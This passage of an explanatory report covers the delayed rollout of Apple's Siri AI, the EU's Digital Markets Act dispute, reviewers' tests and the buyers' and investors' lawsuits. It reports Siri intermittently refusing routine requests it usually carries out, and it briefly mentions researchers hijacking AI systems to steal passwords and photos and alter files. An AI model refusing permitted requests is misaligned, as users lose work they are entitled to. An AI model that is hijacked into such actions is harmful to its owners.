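The October update also let Siri recall what it had told a user in earlier conversations, according to MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for iCloud Storage Get Two New iOS 27 Perks* (2026). Apple then began testing limits on use of the assistant. The iOS 27.3 beta, released to testers on November 16, gives each device a free daily allowance for Siri AI and other features that rely on servers, according to a summary in MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026). Apple says that people who reach a limit will have to wait before using the feature again, and that it will offer more access for a fee.

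### The European Union

Access to Siri AI depends more on where people live than on which language they speak. A French speaker in Montreal with a recent iPhone could start using it in October, but one in Paris could not. The table shows Apple's rules by region.

| Region | iPhone and iPad | Apple Watch | Mac and Vision Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |
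| Most other places | Yes | Yes, with a compatible iPhone | Yes |

Apple's main press release on June 8 said that Watch users in the EU would get Siri AI, but *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), which Apple published the same day, said they would not, because the Watch needs to be paired with an iPhone that has Siri AI. The second version was right, judging by Apple's website for Ireland, which lists the Watch among the excluded devices.

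The dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. The European Commission, which enforces it, says Apple must let other companies' AI assistants use the same iPhone capabilities as Siri, if the user consents. ChatGPT or Claude could then search a user's messages or carry out actions in apps, for example.

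Apple objected that it would have to allow this access from the day Siri AI launched there, before it had safeguards for people's data. An outside assistant could read and send messages, make purchases and open files. Apple also pointed out that researchers had hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos, and to alter files without the owner's consent.

Apple's proposed solution was a Trusted System Agent, software that would sit between other companies' assistants and the phone. Those assistants could do what Siri AI does, but only through this software. Apple wanted to release Siri AI in the EU and then introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. Apple said the Commission had rejected this and every other proposal the company made.

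The Commission replied the next day. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stops the company from introducing new products. Regnier said Apple had not tried to find a solution that complied with the law and had asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. He compared the Commission to a police officer, who can't exempt a driver from the speed limit.

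Apple called the 18 months a gradual rollout and Regnier, speaking for the Commission, called them an exemption, but either way Siri AI would have had a head start. Regnier was right that the law did not forbid the release, and Apple was right that the law, as the Commission reads it, set a condition Apple was not ready to meet. Holding back the release was Apple's decision, but without the DMA Apple would probably have released Siri AI in the EU, since it did offer the assistant there on the Mac and Vision Pro.

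Apple's security argument is a good reason to put safeguards on outside assistants. It is a weaker reason to let Siri launch before them, because the same kind of attack can hijack Siri too. But safeguards take time to build, and the Commission's position leaves Europeans without Siri AI in the meantime. EU officials received hundreds of emails accusing them of denying Europeans the new technology, according to a Financial Times report that MacRumors summarized.

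The two sides also disagree about how serious Apple's proposal was. Apple says it had "designed" the Trusted System Agent. A Commission official told the Financial Times that there had been little contact about the idea and that Apple had supplied only the general concept. The official also said the plan could have kept rivals from competing "for at least two years if not more", longer than the period Apple gave. Outsiders can't tell whose account is closer to the truth without seeing what Apple submitted.

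Cook discussed the matter with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, in a virtual meeting on June 30 that an EU spokesperson called "constructive". On July 16, the European Commission finished a related case against Google. Its decision lists what Google must do to open 11 Android features to other companies' AI services, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page. The decision doesn't bind Apple, but it suggests that the Commission wants access to specific operating system features and would not settle for a general commitment.

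iPhone and iPad users in the EU were still excluded when Apple added the new languages on October 26, as AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) noted. There was no public sign of an agreement by early December.

### China

Apple's exclusion of China is broader than its European restriction and less well explained. It covers the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro, and it applies to all the new Apple Intelligence features, not only Siri AI. Apple cited regulatory requirements in June but gave no date, and it has never named those requirements. Chen (2026) reported both restrictions in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*.

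No public dispute like the one with the Commission has followed, so there is little evidence of how far Apple has got. By early December, Apple had not announced a release in China, and Siri AI did not yet work in Chinese anywhere.

### Judging the February claims

Gurman was right that the new Siri might miss iOS 26.4. If anything, he underestimated the delay, since he had thought web search might still arrive in March. 9to5Mac credited him when the iOS 26.5 beta came out, but it overstated his claim. It wrote that he had reported that Apple "wouldn't make" iOS 26.4, when he had only called a postponement possible.

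The staggered rollout never happened. Gurman may still have been right about Apple's plans in February, because Apple could have been preparing one and then dropped it by late March. But his report was a poor guide to what users would get. Readers who took it to mean that part of the new Siri would arrive in the spring were disappointed twice. His wording did allow for every feature to wait until iOS 27, but it allowed for so many other outcomes that he deserves little credit for predicting it.

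Apple had told CNBC that the new Siri was on track for 2026, and it met that deadline with more than three months to spare. It had not said that everyone would get the assistant at once. English speakers in the United States with a suitable device got what Apple had promised, but iPhone owners in Dublin were still waiting in December, even if they spoke English and had the same phone.

Apple met the deadline, but it released Siri AI as a beta. It had chosen that label by June 8, when it said Siri AI would be "available as a beta" later in the year, so the label was not a response to faults found over the summer. When Apple announced the September release, PhoneArena took the label to mean that the company was "still not quite done ironing out kinks".

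The beta label resembles the "preview" toggle that Gurman had found evidence of in internal versions of iOS 26.5, but it covers the entire assistant, while the toggle applied only to Siri's ability to search personal data. Neither proves that the faults from February remained, since Apple had also called Apple Intelligence a beta in 2024.

The toggle suggests that Apple could have released the personal-data search in May with a warning. It chose not to, although it put a similar warning on all of Siri AI four months later. Either the spring version was too faulty to release even with a warning, or Apple preferred to wait and release everything together.

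## How well does the released Siri work?

The Siri that Apple released in September is good at finding facts in a user's own emails, messages and photos, which was a large part of what Apple had promised in 2024. It can be slow with simple commands, and it sometimes refuses requests that it usually carries out. It is harder to tell how often it fails, because Apple has published test results for its models but not for the assistant as a whole, and reviewers' tests have been small and informal.

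### Apple's own tests

In its June post about the AFM 3 models, Apple reported results from human graders, who were in-house staff for the main tests. In most comparisons, graders saw a new model's answer side by side with an older model's and chose the one they preferred. They assessed qualities such as truthfulness, presentation and how well the model followed instructions.

The last two columns of the table are calculations from Apple's figures. They assume that graders had no preference in the remaining cases.

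| Comparison with Apple's earlier system | Preferred new | Preferred old | No preference | New system's share when graders had a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72% |

Cloud, which handles most server requests, improved much more than Core, the small model that runs on the device. Core improved less on images than on text. Among cases where people had a preference, they chose the new Core just over 61 percent of the time for images and 66 percent for text. Core's other text figure, 45.6 percent, also counts cases where people had no preference, and Apple gave no equivalent for images.

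Graders also scored some answers individually instead of comparing them side by side. Overall satisfaction was about 36 percent higher with Cloud's answers than with those of the 2025 server model, and Cloud followed instructions 21 percent better. Compared with Cloud, Cloud Pro scored about 10 percent higher on satisfaction for text and 14 percent higher for images, and did 14 percent better on math. These gains are all relative, and Apple did not give the underlying scores, so a 10 percent gain could mean a rise from 50 to 55 or from 80 to 88.

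Listeners rated Siri's new voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the old one. For conversational text, such as a message read aloud, the new voice scored 4.24 and the old one 3.82. The voice and dictation results are for Core Advanced, so they don't apply to an iPhone 16.

Apple did not say how many prompts it used or whether graders knew which model wrote each answer. It compared the new models only with its own earlier ones, so a lopsided result like 64.7 to 8.7 may partly reflect how weak the old server model was. The results date from June, when Apple was still working on the models.

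A bigger limitation is that the graders judged answers, while much of Siri's work is taking actions. If someone asks Siri to send Ana a photo, a well-written reply is little use if Siri picks the wrong photo or the wrong Ana. Apple wrote that it evaluates all the features its models power, so it probably has figures for how often Siri completes such tasks, but it published only "a few" of its feature results, those for the voices and dictation.

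### The summer betas

Most reviewers who tried the betas were impressed, often because they were comparing the new Siri with the old one. Techlicious compared the two for a couple of weeks. After turning on a 7:30 alarm, the new Siri could list the others set for around that time, and it understood a request to turn "those" on as well. The reviewer called it a clear step up but said a couple of the headline features "still fall flat".

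Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026) repeated requests from Siri's original launch demonstration. The old Siri had always had trouble with "near my office" in a request for a romantic Italian restaurant, but the new one handled it flawlessly. Bhutani (2026), who tested the first beta for *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, wrote that Siri AI "isn't perfect, but it's off to a solid start".

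Even favorable reviewers found faults. The blog post *The New Siri AI* called the assistant "reliably intelligent" despite "bugs and glitches", and said Apple's dictation was a bit behind. In July, MacStories referred to Siri AI's "(many) current flaws".

These reviews show that outsiders had a working version of the new Siri in June, four months after Gurman reported problems in testing. They are weaker evidence of how well the released version works, because Apple kept changing the software until September.

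### Tests of the public release

*A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, by the technology writer David Pogue (2026), is the most detailed record of the released Siri in use. It quotes Pogue's requests over about a day in late September and gives Siri's replies. Siri gave Pogue what he wanted on 12 of 14 requests between Wednesday and Thursday evening.

| Type of request | Successful | Examples |
|---|---|---|
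| Finding something in his own data | 6 of 7 | A flight time, a hotel loyalty number, the name of a restaurant he had visited |
| Finding outside information | 3 of 4 | The date of a university's family weekend, the driving time with a stop on the way |
| Doing something | 3 of 3 | Correcting a word, splitting a restaurant bill, sending a photo to his wife |

Siri worked out the name of the restaurant, a barbecue place in Austin, from his photos. It also understood "Send this to Nicki" as a request to send the picture on his screen, a task that combines onscreen awareness with an action in an app.

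In one of the two failures, Pogue asked for a photo of himself with Tim Cook. Siri found none, apparently because he had never labeled Cook's face in his photo library. A request for photos of him at Apple Park worked. In the other failure, Pogue asked for the closest food of any kind, and Siri directed him to a vending machine about 450 feet away, inside a locked federal building. Apple's tests can miss this kind of error because a grader reading the answer would have had little reason to mark it down.

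Twelve out of 14 is 86 percent, but 14 requests are too few to establish a success rate. Even if they had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 96 percent. They were not random, because Pogue picked a hectic day to show Siri's potential. Most of the requests also asked for a single fact.

Pogue had earlier put 125 requests to the released version, including one for his driver's license number and one asking what other people needed from him. He concluded that it is "*so* much better than you think". Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), by Jason Snell, reports some surprising successes and "a few failures". Snell agreed that Siri AI "really works". A long list of different requests is a good way to find things Siri can't do at all, but it is less likely to expose intermittent faults.

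In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the podcaster podfeet (2026) noted what Siri got right and wrong in October. Podfeet asked Siri about any past donations to an app called Blip, and within a second or two Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to donate. When podfeet phoned a Las Vegas hotel to change a booking, the call screen showed the confirmation number from an email before anyone answered. Apple had used almost the same task as an example in June, but podfeet didn't have to ask for the number. Podfeet's list of failures is at least as long, though, and most involved routine commands.

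### Comparisons with Gemini and ChatGPT

Reviewers who compared Siri AI with other assistants tended to prefer it for tasks involving their own apps and data. In *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, Singh (2026) had expected Gemini to win easily but, after using both, found that Siri AI fitted more naturally into everyday life because it worked better with other companies' apps. Singh felt that Gemini was "disconnected" from the phone's other apps.

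In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) called Apple's models "subpar compared to the competition" and could not see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. But he also called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air" because it is built into the device, knows about the user and can work with the apps people already have.

These judgments are compatible, because the winner can depend on which questions a reviewer asks. General questions mostly compare the models, which puts Siri AI at a disadvantage. Questions about someone's email and calendar also test what each assistant can access, and Apple gives Siri more access to the iPhone than it gives rival assistants.

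Neither Singh nor Viticci reported a score on a fixed set of tasks. *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions* (Grabham, 2026) used a more controlled method, as did Grabham's earlier comparison with Gemini, but both articles came out during the summer beta. None of these comparisons included Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant.

### Other apps and the October update

Singh praised Siri's links to other apps in comparison with Gemini's, but they are still patchy compared with what users might want. Snell thought the failures Pogue encountered clearly showed that Apple needed to connect Siri to more apps, including Apple's own Health app.

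Siri may not work every time, even with an app that is connected to it. The podcaster podfeet often asks Siri to send Telegram messages on walks. It usually does, but by October it had begun to reply at times, "I'm sorry, but I can't send a Telegram." Podfeet was also almost certain that opening Siri with a keyboard shortcut on the Mac interfered with TextExpander, a program that replaces abbreviations with longer text, but was still waiting to hear from TextExpander's makers.

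Apple's main update to Siri AI so far is iOS 27.2, released on October 26. The Japanese technology site ソフトアンテナ called it the first major update to iOS 27 (*iOS 27.2配信開始 Siri AIが日本語を含む新言語に対応*, 2026), so any Siri fixes in iOS 27.1 were probably small. Developers got the first beta of 27.2 on September 16 (Christoffel, *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages*, 2026), two days after the public release of iOS 27. Apple must therefore have planned much of the update before most users had tried Siri AI.

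In *Everything new in iOS 27.2*, Pandey (2026) highlighted new languages for Siri AI and suggested actions in Messages, not fixes. In *iOS 27.2 now available*, Miller (2026) highlighted a redesigned Health app, but a new design would not by itself let Siri answer questions about health data.

At least one fault disappeared in October. On podfeet's Mac, selecting an old conversation in the Siri app had sometimes opened windows from unrelated apps. The podcaster reported this to Apple, and it stopped with macOS 27.2, the matching Mac update.

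### The faults reported in February

Without failure rates from February, nobody outside Apple can calculate how much Siri has improved since then. Reviews can show that a type of fault still occurs, but a few weeks without that fault would not prove that Apple had fixed it.

| Fault reported in February | State in the public release | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requests not processed properly | Persisting, at least occasionally | podfeet's intermittent refusals |
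| Slow responses | Persisting for some simple commands | Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*; podfeet |
| Inaccuracy | Some errors remain; rate unknown | Pogue's log |
| Cutting off people who speak quickly | Untested | No direct test |
| Trouble with complex requests | Some short ones work; long ones largely untested | Pogue's log |
| Needless hand-offs to ChatGPT | Untested | One report from the beta, which doesn't settle it |

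The refusals are the clearest sign that Siri still mishandles some requests. Besides the trouble with Telegram, podfeet found that Siri usually created reminders but sometimes required the iPhone to be unlocked first, even though podfeet was wearing an unlocked Apple Watch. This may be a security safeguard and not a bug, but a user who can't see the reason would have trouble knowing which it is. Persaud complained about inconsistent bugs in November, after the October update.

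Siri's speed seems to depend on the task. Heer called the new Siri "*really* capable" but found that it took several seconds to pause audio, and he remembered the old Siri being at least a little faster. When podfeet asks the Watch to open the garage door, Siri takes 5 to 10 seconds to pass the command to HomeKit, Apple's smart-home system. But finding the Blip donation, a harder task for a language model, took Siri only a second or two.

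So the model's processing time probably doesn't account for all of the delays. The garage command has to travel from the Watch through other devices, and a weak connection could slow it down. A weak connection would not explain a delay in pausing audio on a single device. Perhaps Siri now sends even simple commands through software designed for complicated ones, whereas the old assistant could match them to a fixed list. Apple has not explained the delays.

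Pogue's log is encouraging about Siri's accuracy, but it is short. It shows that Siri can combine details correctly. For example, Siri added two legs of a drive, 3 hours 9 minutes and 1 hour 47 minutes, to get 4 hours 56 minutes.

None of these reviewers reported testing whether Siri interrupts people who speak quickly. The closest report is podfeet's, that the Watch ignores a command unless the user keeps holding the crown for a full second after speaking. Both problems could involve the software that detects when someone has finished, but podfeet did not link the Watch problem to fast speech. Apple's dictation results don't show whether Siri stops listening too soon, because graders can prefer a transcript without knowing whether that would have happened. A reviewer could test for the fault by speaking the same commands at several speeds and counting how many Siri cut short.

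Pogue's request to send a photo that was already on the screen covered only the last step of the find, edit and send command in Gurman's February article. Success with short requests doesn't reliably predict success with longer ones. In the iPhone test by Jang and colleagues, even the best agent did far worse when a task involved several apps. A comparable test of Siri AI would need a fixed set of tasks, several attempts at each, and a check of what had changed on the phone.

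A user of the iOS 27 beta reported on Apple's developer forums, in *Siri shows contextual and “Siri AI” behaviour independently of Apple Intelligence activation*, that Siri could hand a request to ChatGPT while preserving its original content. This shows that Siri could still use ChatGPT in the beta, but not whether it did so unnecessarily. Pogue mentioned no hand-offs among his 14 requests. To find out whether Apple has fixed the unnecessary hand-offs, testers would have to ask Siri questions it can answer itself and count how many it passes on.

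## What did the delay cost Apple and its customers?

In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit by American iPhone buyers, the most easily measured cost of the delay. Investors also sued Apple over the delay, which held up a home device for about a year and a half. Apple could easily afford all this, because iPhone revenue reached a record while the new Siri was still unavailable.

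### What buyers alleged and what Apple answered

Peter Landsheft filed a proposed class action against Apple in a federal court in California on March 19, 2025, twelve days after the company postponed the personalized Siri. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The court later combined seven similar cases with Landsheft's.

The buyers alleged that Apple had advertised Siri features that did not yet exist, including in a video with the actor Bella Ramsey. They said they would have paid much less for their phones, or not bought them, if they had known. They also cited the National Advertising Division, which reviews advertising claims and had found that Apple's phrase "available now" gave the impression that the new Siri was ready when the phones went on sale.

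The buyers' lawyers set out Apple's defenses in *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (Clarkson, Danitz and King, 2026). Apple said it had told customers from the start that Apple Intelligence would arrive over time, and had already delivered more than 20 of the features. It argued that people buy iPhones for many reasons unrelated to Siri, and that the buyers had not shown that they relied on the Siri advertising. It also said any damages would disappear once the features arrived.

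The last of these arguments worried the buyers' lawyers. In an earlier case against Hewlett-Packard, a judge had refused to let a class action proceed because a software update had given customers "just what they paid for". Apple could hope for the same result if it released the new Siri as a free update. A weakness of this argument is that phones age. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 in September 2024 had already used up two years of its life when Siri AI came out.

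The two sides reached an agreement in principle in December 2025, two months before Gurman reported the testing problems, so his reporting did not prompt the settlement. They signed the full agreement on May 5, 2026. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that Apple admitted no wrongdoing and described the dispute as one over "the availability of two additional features".

### Why a $7 average can become a $61 payment

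The settlement covers U.S. residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model, including the 16e, in the United States between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025. People who bought phones to resell don't qualify. The buyers' lawyers put the class at about 36 million people and the number of phones at 37,078,131.

Dividing $250 million by that number gives $6.74 a phone. But the $250 million also has to cover up to $70 million in lawyers' fees, up to $600,000 in legal expenses, about $5.4 million to run the settlement, and up to $130,000 for the people who brought the case. If the court approves all of it, about $173.8 million will remain, or $4.69 a phone.

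Actual payments should be much larger, because only people who file a claim share the money:

payment per phone = money remaining ÷ number of phones with valid claims, up to $95

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) sets a standard payment of $25, which can rise or fall depending on the number of claims. Apple gets no money back, even if few people file. Any money left after everyone has received $95 would go to class members or, if that is impractical, to a recipient the court approves.

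| Share of eligible phones with a valid claim | Number of phones | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.1 million | $4.69 |
| 18.8% | 7.0 million | $25 |
| 7.7% | 2.8 million | $61 |
| 4.9% or less | 1.8 million or fewer | $95 |

The lawyers listed four comparable settlements, with claim rates of 2.57, 3.35, 3.6 and 18 percent. At any of the three lower rates, the payment would reach its $95 limit. Judge Noël Wise thought in July that this was unlikely, because the administrators planned to contact nearly everyone in the class directly. By November the lawyers expected claimants to get $61.06 a phone, "if not more".

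That figure comes from a survey the lawyers commissioned. Steven Gaskin, a survey specialist, used choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people choose between versions of a product that differ in features and price. Researchers use those choices to estimate how much a single feature adds to the price. Gaskin concluded that "AI Enhanced Siri" added 5.5 percent to the price of an iPhone compared with "Basic Siri". The average phone in the class cost about $1,110, so the increase came to $61.06.

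Across all the phones, that comes to $2.26 billion, about nine times the settlement. This probably overstates what customers lost, because the estimate came from one side in a lawsuit and is based on a feature that never arrives, whereas these buyers eventually got theirs. Clarkson, Danitz and King acknowledged that the premium for a late feature might be smaller.

The settlement could therefore pay some buyers more than the delay cost them and most buyers nothing. If people claim for 2.8 million phones, the owners of the other 34 million or so will get no money, and they will lose the right to sue Apple over the matter unless they opt out.

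Five plaintiffs objected to the settlement terms, saying that some buyers' claims were worth far more than others'. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) rejected this objection on the grounds that the Siri features had the same value on every eligible phone. Buyers' circumstances did differ in other ways. Someone who bought an iPhone 15 Pro in June 2024 waited 27 months for the new Siri, while someone who bought a phone in late March 2025 could have read about the postponement before paying. The settlement screens claimants only by requiring them to confirm that they expected a new Siri feature when they bought the phone and did not receive it.

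The settlement was not final in early December 2026. Judge Wise gave it preliminary approval on July 17, and the claims website was open by September 21, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026). By then Siri AI had been out for a week. Buyers have until December 21 to claim, object or opt out. The judge later moved the final hearing forward from September to February 24, 2027, as MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reported. If she approves the settlement, payments will follow 60 days after it takes effect, or later if anyone appeals.

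### The investors' lawsuit

Shareholders are suing separately, and the buyers' settlement does not affect their case. A pension fund for police officers in Coral Springs, Florida, filed the suit in July 2025, according to BLB&G's *City of Coral Springs Police Officers’ Pension Plan v. Apple Inc*. South Korea's National Pension Service, the world's third-largest pension fund, now leads the case and filed a new version of the complaint on January 28, 2026. The defendants are Apple, Cook, Federighi, two finance chiefs and a senior director of AI.

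Half of the investors' case is about Siri and half is about the App Store. A court had ordered Apple to let developers direct App Store customers to other ways of paying, and the investors say Apple misled them about whether it was obeying the order.

On Siri, the fund alleges that Apple "barely possessed a working prototype" when it announced the features in June 2024, and that it showed video mock-ups of technology that did not exist. KTMC's *Apple, Inc*, a case summary by the fund's law firm, gives these as allegations under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main U.S. law against securities fraud. To win, the fund would have to prove several things:

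- Apple made a false or misleading statement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor.
- The people responsible knew it was misleading, or were reckless about whether it was.
- Investors relied on it when they traded. For a widely traded share like Apple's, courts usually presume this, on the theory that the price reflects public statements.
- Investors lost money because the truth came out, and not for some other reason.

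The investors' case is harder to win than the buyers'. Under much consumer protection law, the test is whether an advertisement was likely to mislead, whatever the company intended, but investors have to show what executives knew. Apple says there is no proof that it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to Reuters' *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026).

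Federighi's account that a first version already worked in June 2024 helps Apple on this point, because a company that sincerely expects to finish a product in six months and fails has made a bad forecast rather than committed fraud. But Federighi is a defendant and gave this account a year later, and a prototype that works in a demonstration can still be far from a finished product. Internal documents from 2024 would be much better evidence of what executives believed.

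The fund would also have to show that Siri news caused the losses. It points to March 2025, when Apple announced the postponement and Morgan Stanley downgraded the company, citing a survey that suggested fewer people would upgrade to the iPhone 16. Apple replied that the fund had made "a massive and unsupported leap" in blaming fraud for "temporary price drops", according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026). Some investors may have sold at the bottom, so the later recovery in the share price does not rule out losses.

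The case does not cover Gurman's February 2026 report. The fund filed its complaint two weeks before the report and is suing only for people who bought shares between May 3, 2024, and May 1, 2025. Investors who bought later and lost money when the stock fell in February would need a new claim, which would be weak because Apple had publicly promised only a release in 2026 and kept that promise.

On February 25, Apple asked Judge Wise, who is also handling the buyers' case, to dismiss the suit. Both sides have since finished their written arguments, and KTMC lists no decision. At this stage the judge is deciding whether the allegations are detailed enough for the suit to proceed, not whether they are true.

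### The home display that waited for Siri

Apple also reportedly planned to release a smart home display, code-named J490, in spring 2025. In March 2026 it postponed the device again to wait for the new Siri. The display went on sale as HomeView on November 13, 2026, 60 days after Siri AI was released.

The delay mattered more for this product than for the iPhone. People buy a phone for its camera, apps and messages, and can ignore Siri. But they expect to talk to a screen on a kitchen wall from across the room, so a poor assistant would have made it much less useful.

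Apple therefore lost about a year and a half of sales, while Amazon and Google, which had sold such displays since the late 2010s, kept the market to themselves for longer. It is unclear how much revenue Apple lost, because its accounts combine home products with watches, headphones and accessories, and some people who would have bought the display in 2025 will buy it now.

### What record iPhone sales can show

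Apple's iPhone revenue was $69.1 billion in the last three months of 2024, the iPhone 16's first holiday season, slightly less than a year earlier. In the same months of 2025, it rose 23 percent to a record $85.3 billion. The personalized Siri was unavailable in both periods. The $250 million settlement equals less than seven hours of iPhone revenue at the 2025 rate.

The 2025 figure is good evidence that most buyers were not waiting for Siri. By then Apple had publicly delayed the features until 2026. Buyers who knew this and wanted the new Siri had a reason to wait, yet Apple sold more than ever.

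We can learn much less from the 2024 figure, because Apple was still promoting the new Siri that autumn and a customer who believed the advertising had no reason to wait. The buyers' lawyers would have expected strong sales in that period, since they claimed that the advertising had persuaded people to buy. Weak sales might have meant that customers did not care about Siri or did not believe Apple.

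Record iPhone revenue also doesn't show how many sales Apple lost to the delay. If 2 percent of the people who would otherwise have bought an iPhone in late 2025 had waited for the new Siri, Apple would have lost about $1.7 billion out of a potential $87 billion. That loss would be nearly seven times the settlement, yet Apple would still have set a record. Apple might have received much of the money later, when those people bought a phone. The 2025 phones were also a new generation, and their other improvements could have raised sales enough to hide any effect of the delay.

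Sales figures are an even poorer guide to what customers lost. Someone can buy a phone mainly for its camera and still pay a little extra because of a promised assistant. Gaskin's survey tried to measure that kind of loss. In the Morgan Stanley survey that the buyers cited, prospective iPhone buyers wanted the upgraded Siri more than any other Apple Intelligence feature. That is compatible with record sales, because the survey compared Siri only with Apple's other AI features, and people may not have been buying iPhones for any of them.
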